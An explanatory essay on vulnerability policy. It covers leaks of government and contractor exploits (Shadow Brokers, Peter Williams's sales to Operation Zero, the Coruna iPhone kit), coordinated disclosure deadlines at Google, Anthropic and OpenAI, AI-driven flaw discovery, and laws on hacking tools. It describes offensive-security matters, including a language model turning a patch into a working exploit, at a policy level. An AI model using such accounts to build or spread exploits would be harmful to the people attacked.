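The leak was only part of the cause. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, so it could reach machines that had the patch. Once Microsoft published the patch, skilled attackers could have studied it and built their own exploit. The Shadow Brokers saved them that work and gave everyone a reliable exploit while many organisations were still deciding when to update. The NSA gave its warning years after it found the flaw but a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and anyone who installed the patch in that month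 was protected against it.

Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home a vast amount of secret material over two decades, and a court sentenced him to nine years in 2019, but prosecutors never charged him with passing any of it on. The agency may also have lost tools by means other than theft. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of related NSA tools by March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers released them. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them after observing an NSA attack. If so, the agency exposed its method by using it, and better security for the original files would not have prevented that.

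### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

Peter Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he joined one of the firms that became Trenchant. In April 2022, he used the name John Taylor to contact Operation Zero, a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer, and sold it a first tool for $240,000 in cryptocurrency. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports, from court papers, that he copied code from Trenchant's isolated network, in Washington and Sydney, to a portable drive, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent the code to Operation Zero. His contracts offered further payments for keeping the tools working after the sale.

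In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams had just become general manager, and the company had him supervise the person running its internal inquiry. Trenchant's managers later suspected a developer of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser. Williams suspended him by video call, and the company later fired him. The developer told TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhones and had no access to the Chrome tools. Meanwhile, Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, which suggested that it was being passed around. He kept selling anyway. In June 2025 he agreed to sell an eighth tool for $500,000, days before he met FBI agents to discuss who might have stolen the code. He told them that an insider could have copied it to an external device. In August the FBI confronted him with his contracts and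 payment receipts, and he confessed.

Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a federal judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He had received about $1.3 million of the $4 million promised in his contracts.

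The department puts Trenchant's loss at $35 million, a figure Williams admitted. That figure is less reliable than it seems, because he had given the FBI the same number as his own estimate for just two of the tools. Zero Day reports that the court ordered him to pay the companies $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million. None of these amounts measures the harm to anyone the tools were used against. US intelligence agencies gave the judge a statement about the harm, but it is sealed.

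On the day of the sentence, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner. According to MeriTalk, the Treasury said the broker had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", but did not name the user. One of the broker's sanctioned associates is a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang whose victims include American hospitals.

Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products rather than classified government ones, and that prosecutors had no evidence his client knew the tools would go to the Russian state. The charge partly reflected this, as prosecutors treated the case as a theft from Trenchant. But the judge said the case necessarily involved national security, and Williams accepted that he had harmed American and Australian intelligence.

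### Where did Coruna come from?

A week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Coruna* (2026), which traces an iPhone toolkit through three sets of users. The toolkit, which its developers apparently called Coruna, contained 23 exploits, arranged in five chains, for versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. In February 2025 a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using the whole kit on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who visited with a vulnerable iPhone.

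Google does not name the kit's maker and says it is unclear how the kit spread. Evidence of an American origin comes from other sources. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna at least in part, and a co-founder of the phone-security company iVerify said the code resembled modules publicly attributed to the US government. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes both. Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, compared the code with that of Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign it had uncovered in 2023 on its own employees' iPhones. It concluded that Coruna was an updated version of the framework used in that campaign and that the same author had written the central exploits in both. As a victim of the campaign, Kaspersky has an interest in the matter, but other researchers can check its comparison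 of the code.

I would put the Trenchant origin at probable, on the word of two anonymous insiders and some supporting code analysis.

Williams's role is less certain. The dates fit, a Russian broker bought his tools, and suspected Russian spies later used Coruna. One of his contracts, for $2 million, came soon after Operation Zero raised its prices for phone exploits. But the public court records never identify the eight tools, so Schneier on Security goes beyond those records when it suggests that a Trenchant employee sold Coruna to the Russian government. The kit could also have leaked from a customer. It seems less likely that someone copied it from a live attack, because the criminals had a developer's version that still contained the internal names.

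People are still using Coruna, whoever leaked it. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an advertising operation that used kits from the Coruna family and a similar one, DarkSword, against iPhone owners in more than 47 countries between May and November 2026. iVerify estimates that there were 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 consumer iPhones it monitored (Help Net Security, *An Instagram ad was all it took*, 2026). That estimate includes other spyware, and nobody has published a total for Coruna's victims or their losses.

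Apple had already fixed all the flaws by the time Google saw the kit in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). Apple made at least some of those fixes because Kaspersky, a target of the earlier campaign, detected it and reported it. There is no public sign that the tools' owner warned Apple. By the time the FBI contacted Trenchant in October 2024, a warning about these flaws would have been too late to prompt a first patch, but it might have helped Apple alert people with older phones.

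### Would better custody have been enough?

The case for better custody is strong because the known leaks involved ordinary security failures. Williams could copy code to a portable drive without setting off an alarm, and he then oversaw the search for the thief. Requiring two people to approve any copy, and sending the logs to someone outside the manager's control, would have made his crime much harder. The CIA also lost a large set of hacking tools in 2016 and found out only when WikiLeaks announced them a year later. An internal review, which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives.

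The opposing view is that any large stockpile leaks sooner or later, since many people need access to it for many years. Suppose, hypothetically, that 500 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 5% a year and 39% over ten years. If better controls reduce each person's chance to 1 in 100,000, the ten-year figure falls to about 5%. On these assumptions, better custody can greatly reduce the risk but never eliminate it. If custody fails, more tools get out when the stockpile is larger.

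The public record doesn't show how often exploitation tools are stolen or leaked. The NSA, the CIA and Trenchant all lost tools within about a decade, which suggests poor security, but news reports don't cover agencies that have kept their tools safe or thefts that nobody has noticed.

Custody also protects only the stored copy of a tool, and using the tool can still expose it. Kaspersky caught Triangulation by monitoring its own office Wi-Fi, and the Chinese group Symantec described may have learned from an NSA operation in much the same way. An agency can reduce this risk by using its best tools rarely, but it then has a weaker reason to leave Tarn's customers exposed.

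Better custody would probably have stopped Williams, but it would not make a large stockpile safe to keep indefinitely. An agency that keeps flaws secret needs to decide in advance what to do if one leaks. The most useful rule would be to tell the product's maker as soon as there is good reason to suspect a leak, without waiting for proof or the next annual review. Officials will be reluctant because the suspicion might be wrong, and the patch would end every operation that relies on the flaw, including those of allies who bought the same tool.

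## How are newly found flaws shared so that they get fixed first?

If the student who found the missing check in Tarn's gateway posted it online, hospitals and attackers would learn of it at the same time, but only the attackers could act immediately. Under coordinated disclosure, the student tells Tarn privately first, so that it has time to fix the flaw before the details are published. The practice began as a custom among researchers and companies, and the finder's threat to publish is still the main way of enforcing it.

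### From report to publication

The student first needs to find a contact at Tarn. Many makers publish an address for security reports, and if Tarn has none, CERT/CC or a national agency can pass the report on. A good report includes the affected version, enough detail for Tarn's engineers to reproduce the fault, and the date the student intends to publish.

The engineers then confirm that the flaw is real and that a stranger could reach it, and work out which versions contain it. They score its severity, write a patch and test it on every version Tarn still supports. Meanwhile, everyone who knows about the flaw is under an embargo: they agree to keep it secret until a set date. Most embargoes are promises without a contract.

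During the embargo, Tarn reserves a CVE number for the flaw. Large makers can issue their own numbers, and smaller ones get them from another authorised body. The public entry stays empty until the agreed day, when Tarn releases the patch, publishes a notice and fills in the entry. The hospitals' scanning software can then match the number to the machines that need the patch.

The student may publish a technical account that day or some weeks later. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used products, publishes such accounts because defenders use them to test whether a patch works. Skilled attackers can usually work out the details from the patch anyway.

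### Many makers, one flaw

Suppose the missing check is in a free login library that Tarn and thirty other companies build into their products. The library's maintainers could fix the flaw in a day, but each company must then add the fix to its own product, test it and ship it. If the maintainers publish the fix before every company has done so, they reveal a flaw that some products still have.

When a student finds a flaw in a software library that several companies use, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can help. Its staff work out which companies use the library, contact them privately and try to get them to agree on one date for publishing the flaw. CERT/CC can't force the companies to act, but a company that ignores a student may respond to CERT/CC.

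Each company that joins an embargo could leak it. By default, Project Zero does not share its reports with affected third parties, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about who is included. Instead, as Willis (2025) announced, it publicly names the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, without describing the flaw. Companies that use the product then know to expect a patch. Project Zero makes rare exceptions to its deadlines, as when it waited 216 days to publish Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers.

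An embargo also binds only the people who know about it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how, in spring 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with the organisations that distribute Linux to keep a flaw secret for five days. The embargo lasted a few hours because other people had independently found the same class of flaw and published it before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

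### Why set a deadline?

Project Zero's researchers spent more than a decade letting makers choose when flaws were published. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team then gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. By July 2025, only 95 of 2,131 flaws had been published without a patch. The team also reports that one maker responded 40% faster over seven years. These are its own figures, with no comparison group, and it acknowledges that some makers put its reports ahead of other people's. Still, it's hard to see why makers would have sped up so much without the deadline.

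The drawback is that Google sometimes publishes a flaw that nobody has fixed. Project Zero used to argue that this gave attackers little help, because a typical report covers only one part of an attack, and anyone able to build the other parts could find another flaw. AI has weakened that argument. The Decoder reports that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, used a language model to turn a patch for React, a popular web framework, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. The same work used to take experienced engineers days.

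AI has also weakened the case for waiting to publish flaws. When Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April, the company said ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. Secrecy now protects customers for less time, but publishing an unfixed flaw probably does them more harm than before. A shorter deadline therefore helps only if makers can fix the flaw in time.

Google's Project Zero used to publish a flaw's details 30 days after the maker released a fix, if the fix was on time. On 13 November 2026, it switched to publishing 90 days after it reports the flaw, whatever the maker has done (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). For now, this favours makers that patch quickly. If a maker ships a patch on day 20, its customers have 70 days to install it before the details come out, instead of 30. If the maker takes all 90 days, its customers have no time to install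 the patch before publication, where they previously had 30 days.

The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Under the 30-day limit, Tarn's day-20 patch would leave the hospitals ten days to install it. In Verizon's data, the median time to a full fix was 43 days, even for flaws already under attack. Silvanovich replies that attackers can now work from the patch almost immediately, so the extra weeks gave customers a false sense of secrecy. Google is phasing the change in because makers warned that a sudden cut could expose users, delay more serious reports and lead some companies to stop trying.

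AI developers have had to write their own disclosure rules because their models find flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines open-ended, on the grounds that more complex bugs might need longer collaboration to fix. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) instead cuts the company's 90-day disclosure timeline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

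| Who sets the deadline | Usual time before publication | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 or 45 days by severity | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Case by case |
| OpenAI (2025 policy) | No fixed limit | Case by case |

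Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives a maker who is close to a fix 14 more days. If a maker does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It also normally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, a delay that Google has dropped.

The two companies also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because severity has no bearing on how likely attackers are to find the flaw. That is true, but severity does affect how much harm they can do, and a maker with three engineers has to choose which flaws to fix first. Anthropic's two tiers seem to suit small projects better.

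### What the law adds

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes part of this process compulsory. Its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure law. A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, but small companies are not fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

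The student's report alone would not trigger this duty, because nobody is attacking the gateway yet. If a hospital in Lyon later finds an intruder who got in through the missing check, Tarn's 24 hours begin when Tarn learns of the intrusion. China's 48-hour rule also covers flaws that nobody has used.

American law relies more on encouragement. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes sharing voluntary, but protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, including flaws, with one another or with the government, if they meet its conditions. It also gives them some antitrust protection and exempts what they share from public-records requests.

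Congress let the act lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it six weeks later, and has since kept it in force with short extensions. It is due to expire again in December 2026. If it does, companies can still share information, but their lawyers will have more reason to check each exchange first, which could delay sharing during an attack.

### More flaws, but more attacks?

So far, the clearest effect of AI on disclosure is a rise in the number of flaws. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* cites the security company VulnCheck, which counted 100,000 flaws discovered in 2026 by November, more than twice the total for 2025. Garrity (2026), in *The First CVE Wave*, found that Google had published more than six times as many CVEs for its Chrome browser by May as a year earlier. The number of CVEs issued through GitHub, where much of the world's open-source code is kept, had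 risen almost as steeply. No single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of GitHub's CVEs, so the rise there did not come from one company using one model.

Attacks have not risen nearly as fast. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) checked 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery against VulnCheck's list of flaws known to be under attack. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to VulnCheck's overall rate of 1.4% for the half-year.

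The match is less close than it looks. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2% by chance. The 1.4% also measures something slightly different, because it divides all the flaws that VulnCheck newly found to be under attack, many of them published in earlier years, by the number of flaws published in those six months. The AI-assisted finds were mostly new, and attackers often take months to exploit a flaw. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that the main discovery programmes at Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI began only in April and May.

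The study also can't show what attackers find with AI, because they don't report it. A low rate is what one would expect if disclosure were working and patches were arriving first. The figures are decent evidence that a flaw found with AI is no more dangerous than any other once it is public, but weak evidence about flaws that have been found but not disclosed.

Evidence on whether attackers are exploiting flaws faster is mixed. The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but the share that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%.

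### What has Project Glasswing fixed?

Garrity also examined Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations its restricted Mythos models to find flaws. Anthropic also uses the models itself to search open-source software. It had reported 23,019 findings. Garrity could trace 126 published CVEs to those findings, and attackers had exploited one of the 126.

The other 22,893 may include real flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. Some maintainers fix a flaw without requesting a CVE, and others have not yet reached the publication date. Anthropic's figures, published on 2 November 2026, show what happens to the findings.

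| Stage | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Everything Claude flagged |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Checked by outside security firms |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Judged real, including some already known or unlikely to get a fix |
| Reported | 5,087 | Sent to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Answered by the maintainer |
| Patched | 629 | Fix released, though users may not have installed it |
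| CVEs | 230 | Catalogue numbers issued, whether or not a patch exists |

The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a less favorable recount by Garrity in November, which found that the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger included 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals, and that only 217 were marked fixed. The duplicates may include cases where Claude found the same flaw twice, so they aren't a reliable measure of rediscovery.

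Many of the reports are only weeks old, so the number of patches should rise. The backlog of unreviewed candidate flaws is harder to excuse. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it reviewed about 6,000 candidates in six months. At that pace, the roughly 28,000 that nobody has reviewed or reported would take more than two years to review, even if Claude found nothing new.

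Shorter deadlines don't reduce this wait, because the deadline for each flaw starts only when Anthropic sends the report. Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with any project before sending it large numbers of reports. If Claude finds a hundred flaws in a library whose maintainers can handle ten a month, Anthropic holds the last ten for nine months before their 30-day deadlines start.

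### The people who write the patches

Volunteers do much of this work. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Daniel Stenberg of curl received 45 reports from Anthropic and had gone through 34 of them by 6 November. He had to read each one, though 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low in severity. Other projects may get more useful reports, because curl is among the most heavily checked programs in existence. Stenberg says that earlier AI tools led to hundreds of bug fixes in curl.

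The CVE Program (2026) held an online conference on the problem on 30 July, and more than 700 people registered. Some participants described ten times as many reports as before. Obviously bad reports were becoming rarer, but the long, polished ones replacing them were arguably worse, because refuting them takes an expert's time. Participants called checking and sorting reports the main bottleneck, and many mentioned burnout. A minority had noticed no real change. The organisers treated their poll as a trial run, and people with many reports to handle were probably the most likely to attend.

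Speakers disagreed about how worried to be. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the catalogue exists to name flaws, so its growth partly reflects better record-keeping. Chris Nims said that AI now writes many of the fixes at the bank Capital One, and that engineers there accept about 80% of those AI-written fixes unchanged. Nims added that fixing a flaw can take less time than debating whether it matters. Skipping that debate makes sense for a bank that releases software often, but it is harder for a volunteer with a day job. The conference ended without agreement on how far to change the CVE system.

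Participants largely agreed that finders should send proof, tests and a proposed patch, and that companies that depend on free software should help fix it. In June 2026, about 20 organisations, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, launched Akrites to give important open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process, according to *Policy Pulse*. Anthropic has also started a free scanning service for projects that ask for it. The service's unreviewed findings have no publication deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Security researcher Marcus Hutchins has warned that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up" under Google's new deadlines, ITPro reports.

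### Gold Eagle and the danger of one big list

Some of this work is wasted, as when eleven people report the same flaw and somebody has to read all eleven reports. A clearinghouse could merge them, check the result once and send the maker one report. The US executive order of 2 June 2026 called for such a body, which became Gold Eagle. Companies take part voluntarily, which is one reason the 2015 act's protection from lawsuits matters. There is little public information about how Gold Eagle works, so it's hard to say whether it saves maintainers any work yet.

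Katie Moussouris has warned that thieves would want such a store, and similar ones have been broken into before. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had used a stolen password to read 185 private bug reports, 53 of them about severe flaws, and had used at least one of the flaws against Firefox users. Reuters reported in 2017 that hackers had broken into Microsoft's internal database of unfixed flaws four years earlier. A national clearinghouse would hold flaws in many companies' products at once. But leaving the flaws with their finders does not avoid the problem, since Anthropic already holds tens of thousands of unreviewed candidates.

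Europeans had this argument while drafting the Cyber Resilience Act. In October 2023, more than 50 security specialists wrote to EU lawmakers that requiring reports within 24 hours would give dozens of government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws. They proposed that makers report only after a fix was available, and that the law forbid agencies to use the reports for spying or attacks. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline, but the early notices need only general information. In exceptional cases, the national team that receives a report can delay passing on the details. Gold Eagle could adopt the specialists' proposed ban on offensive use, which would address some companies' worries about the NSA's role in it.

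A clearinghouse could also store less information about each flaw. Anthropic, for example, publishes a hash for each finding in its ledger. A hash is a string of characters computed from the details, which cannot practically be recovered from it. Outsiders can later use the hash to check that the company did not alter its account. But two people who describe the same flaw in different words produce unrelated hashes, so a clearinghouse that wants to merge duplicates has to hold some of the details.

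Whoever runs the store could delete the details of each flaw once a patch is out. The size of the store would then depend on how quickly makers fix flaws. With 1,000 new flaws arriving each month, a thief who broke in would find about 1,000 unfixed flaws if makers took one month to fix each, and about 6,000 if they took six months.

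## Is it legal to publish or own a hacking tool, and what does publication do?

Suppose the student who found the missing check in Tarn's gateway also wrote a working exploit to prove that the flaw could be used in an attack. Once Tarn has released its patch, the student could delete the exploit, send it to a few security companies or post it for anyone to download. Criminal law in Europe and the United States generally permits all three if the student means no harm, though British law leaves some doubt about posting it. It's much harder to say whether posting the exploit would do more good than harm.

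### Free tools and licensed ones

If the student posts the exploit, somebody may turn it into a module for Metasploit, a free collection of testing tools. The programmer H. D. Moore released it in 2003, and Rapid7 has owned it since 2009. It holds a large library of exploits in a common format, so testers don't have to write new software for each flaw. *AppMine* (2019) describes researchers who ran Metasploit modules against their own copies of flawed web applications to produce realistic attacks for a detection system.

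Testers argue for making such tools open because small companies and councils can afford them, and because a tester can read an exploit's code before running it on a hospital's gateway, to check that it won't crash the machine. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) adds that open tools help new researchers learn.

Attackers can download published hacking tools as easily as anyone else. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists many groups that have done so. For Intezer's *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020), the researcher Paul Litvak compiled dozens of open-source attack libraries and searched malware for the resulting code. According to Information Security Buzz (2020), his data covered 129 tools, whose users ranged from low-level gangs to state groups. This shows that attackers save work by using public tools, but not how many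 attacks they would have abandoned without them.

Cobalt Strike, released in 2012, is a commercial product now owned by the American company Fortra. It imitates an intruder already inside a network, so that a client can find out whether its staff would notice. Fortra says it vets buyers, and export rules restrict some foreign sales. But vetting affects only people who try to buy the product. SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years* explains that intruders have mostly used cracked copies, usually of older versions.

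### What the criminal law forbids

The main international rule is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime. It requires member states to criminalise making, selling, distributing or possessing certain tools for computer offences. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters debated at length which tools to include. They decided against covering only tools made exclusively for crime, because prosecutors would have faced an almost impossible burden of proof, and against covering every tool, because guilt would then have depended entirely on intent. They settled on tools "designed or adapted primarily" for an offence, and expected this test to exclude most dual-use tools.

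The holder must also act "without right" and directly intend that someone use the tool for an offence. Knowing that a criminal might use it is not enough. The convention expressly exempts authorised testing and protection of a system. The explanatory report treats lawful government activity as "with right", so the agency that kept Tarn's flaw could lawfully hold an exploit for it.

| Law | Tools it covers | Required state of mind | Authorised testing |
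|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Those designed or adapted primarily for a computer offence | Intent that someone use the tool for an offence | Exempt |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime, Article 11 | The same | The same | Exempt |
| British Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any program or data | Intent or, for a supplier, belief that an offence is likely | No express exemption |
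| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Programs whose purpose is a data offence | Intent to prepare an offence | Outside the offence, on the Constitutional Court's reading |

The newer UN treaty, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), largely copies the Budapest wording but adds obtaining a tool to the list of acts. Both treaties let a state opt out of most of the article, though not of the ban on distributing stolen passwords.

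Section 3A of the British act is broader. A person commits an offence by supplying a tool they believe is likely to be used for a computer offence, even if they hope it won't be. Read literally, this could cover a student who posts an exploit while expecting criminals to download it. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a tool has a legitimate market and how widely people use it lawfully. This reduces the student's risk but still leaves the outcome to a prosecutor's judgement.

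German researchers had a similar worry when section 202c took effect in 2007, and some took their tools offline. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the section covers a program only if its maker developed or altered it with the intent that it be used for an offence, and that intent is outwardly visible. A program's suitability for crime is not enough. The court also held that a tester who obtains real malware for authorised work is not preparing a crime.

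The United States has no general federal law against owning a hacking tool, and it used the Budapest Convention's opt-out for tools that damage data or systems. Federal prosecutors instead charge toolmakers with crimes such as conspiracy. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped the spread of WannaCry, pleaded guilty in 2019 over banking malware he had helped create years earlier.

### Researchers without permission

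The treaties' exemptions cover tools for authorised testing, but independent researchers often have no authorisation. The student can buy one of Tarn's gateways and examine it at home with little risk under these laws. But checking whether a hospital's live gateway has the flaw could be unlawful access, whatever the motive. CyberScoop published a similar criticism of the UN treaty, arguing that its ban on interfering with systems could discourage legitimate tests unless the treaty explicitly protects researchers.

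Some governments have begun to fill this gap. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to protect researchers looking for flaws from punishment for some unauthorised access. To qualify, researchers must do no more than is needed to find the flaw, report it promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority, and seek no profit beyond their normal pay. They must also delete any data they obtained within ten days of the fix. The law doesn't protect disruptive or deceptive methods such as phishing.

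Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the same month that the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers. Germany's justice ministry published a draft exemption in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it. Since 2022, American researchers have depended on a Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith research under the federal hacking statute, but the policy does not stop companies from suing them.

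The Portuguese model is better than relying on prosecutors' restraint, because a researcher can read the conditions beforehand. It protects the search for a flaw but gives the student no general right to publish an exploit afterwards.

### The exploit GitHub removed

Most exploit code reaches the public through privately owned websites, whose owners can remove it without a court order. On 10 March 2021, the researcher Nguyen Jang posted code on GitHub that combined two flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released patches eight days earlier, but several groups were already breaking into unpatched servers. GitHub removed the code within hours. Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github* quotes GitHub's explanation that the code was for a recently disclosed flaw under active attack.

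Jang accepted the removal but said the code was meant to warn people to patch. It didn't work as published, but other researchers got it working after some changes. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Katie Moussouris argued that a working exploit can persuade organisations to install a patch, while other analysts replied that small organisations can't always patch quickly. Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary suggested that researchers keep the exploit private and publish defensive advice based on it.

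Some critics accused GitHub of protecting its owner's products. Hutchins disagreed, saying in Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* that GitHub had also removed exploits for other companies' software. *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, by the security company Tenable, objected instead that the removal kept defenders from studying the code but did not stop attackers.

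GitHub changed its policy that June after a month of public comment. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explicitly permits dual-use security content and assumes that people who post it mean well. It forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example to host code that malware downloads. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may also restrict dual-use content, usually by requiring a login, and the owner can appeal.

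Under the new wording, GitHub probably could not justify removing code like Jang's just because attackers were exploiting the same flaw elsewhere. It would need to show that they were using its site to deliver the exploit. The rule is clearer for researchers, but it does little to stop attackers from copying the code to another server and using it from there.

### Did the Cobalt Strike crackdown work?

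Fortra had more options against cracked copies because it owned the software. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced joint action with Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that health organisations use to share information about threats. A court order issued by a federal court in New York on 31 March 2023 allowed them to disrupt the servers criminals were using with the cracked copies. Their case relied partly on copyright. Microsoft linked ransomware families that used such copies to more than 68 attacks on health organisations in over 19 countries.

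Police carried out another takedown in mid-2024 as part of Morpheus, a three-year investigation led by Britain's National Crime Agency. Investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, who took down 593 of them, or 86%. By March 2025, according to Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*, the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 domains, and malicious servers in the United States now stayed up for less than a week after detection.

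The 80% figure comes from the seller, which didn't give the counts behind it. Mandiant's sightings of Beacon, Cobalt Strike's main component, have also fallen steeply. But Beacon's share of investigations had already dropped from more than a quarter to 15% in 2022, before the court order, so the crackdown can't explain the whole fall.

Some attackers changed tools. In August 2022 Microsoft's researchers reported that both criminals and state groups were adopting Sliver, a free testing tool, as a substitute. A month earlier, the security company Palo Alto Networks had described attackers' use of Brute Ratel, another commercial product. Security products had become good at recognising Beacon, so intruders had a reason to switch even before any court acted.

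The crackdown probably made Cobalt Strike less convenient for criminals, which matters to a hospital facing a gang with no other tool ready, but nobody has shown that it reduced the total number of break-ins. A similar crackdown on Sliver or Metasploit would be hard because their licences let anyone copy them, so their owners can't sue over unauthorised copies.

### Does publishing an exploit cause attacks?

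The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) is the most direct attempt to measure the effect of publishing exploit code. Kenna Security, which sells vulnerability-management software, commissioned it. The researchers studied almost 60,000 flaws published between 2017 and 2020, using repair records from nearly 500 organisations and data on attacks. They compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with those whose code came out afterwards.

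Attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code was published before the patch. Defenders did not seem to benefit. They took an average of 63 days to fix these flaws, compared with 53 for the others, and the signatures that security products use to detect attacks arrived later. Among flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without.

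Kenna Security's study tested only two other explanations for the earlier attacks, faster repair and faster detection, though the company claimed to have ruled out all of them. The study didn't rule out that attackers and publishers choose the same flaws, since both prefer flaws that affect popular products and give full control. This problem is called confounding, because a third factor, here the appeal of the flaw, could lead to both publication and earlier attacks.

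An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, 100 of them in popular products. Attackers use 20% of the flaws in popular products and 1% of the rest, regardless of whether exploit code is public. Researchers publish code for half of the flaws in popular products and 5% of the rest. Attackers will then use about 11% of the flaws with public code and 2% of those without. Public code appears to make an attack more than five times as likely, although in this example it does not influence attackers.

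In the Cyentia data, attackers used about 20% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of the rest, a ratio of nearly eight. The invented example shows that this gap alone can't establish whether publishing code leads to more attacks, though it doesn't prove that confounding explains the gap. The researchers repeated one comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, and the difference in attack activity grew from 15-fold to nearly 30-fold. That makes severity a less likely explanation, but the comparison doesn't account for product popularity.

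Attacks can also prompt publication, as they did with Exchange. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) uses the existence of a Metasploit module to help predict which flaws attackers will use, and the prediction can be good whether the module causes attacks or only marks an attractive flaw. But a decision about whether to publish depends on whether the module causes attacks.

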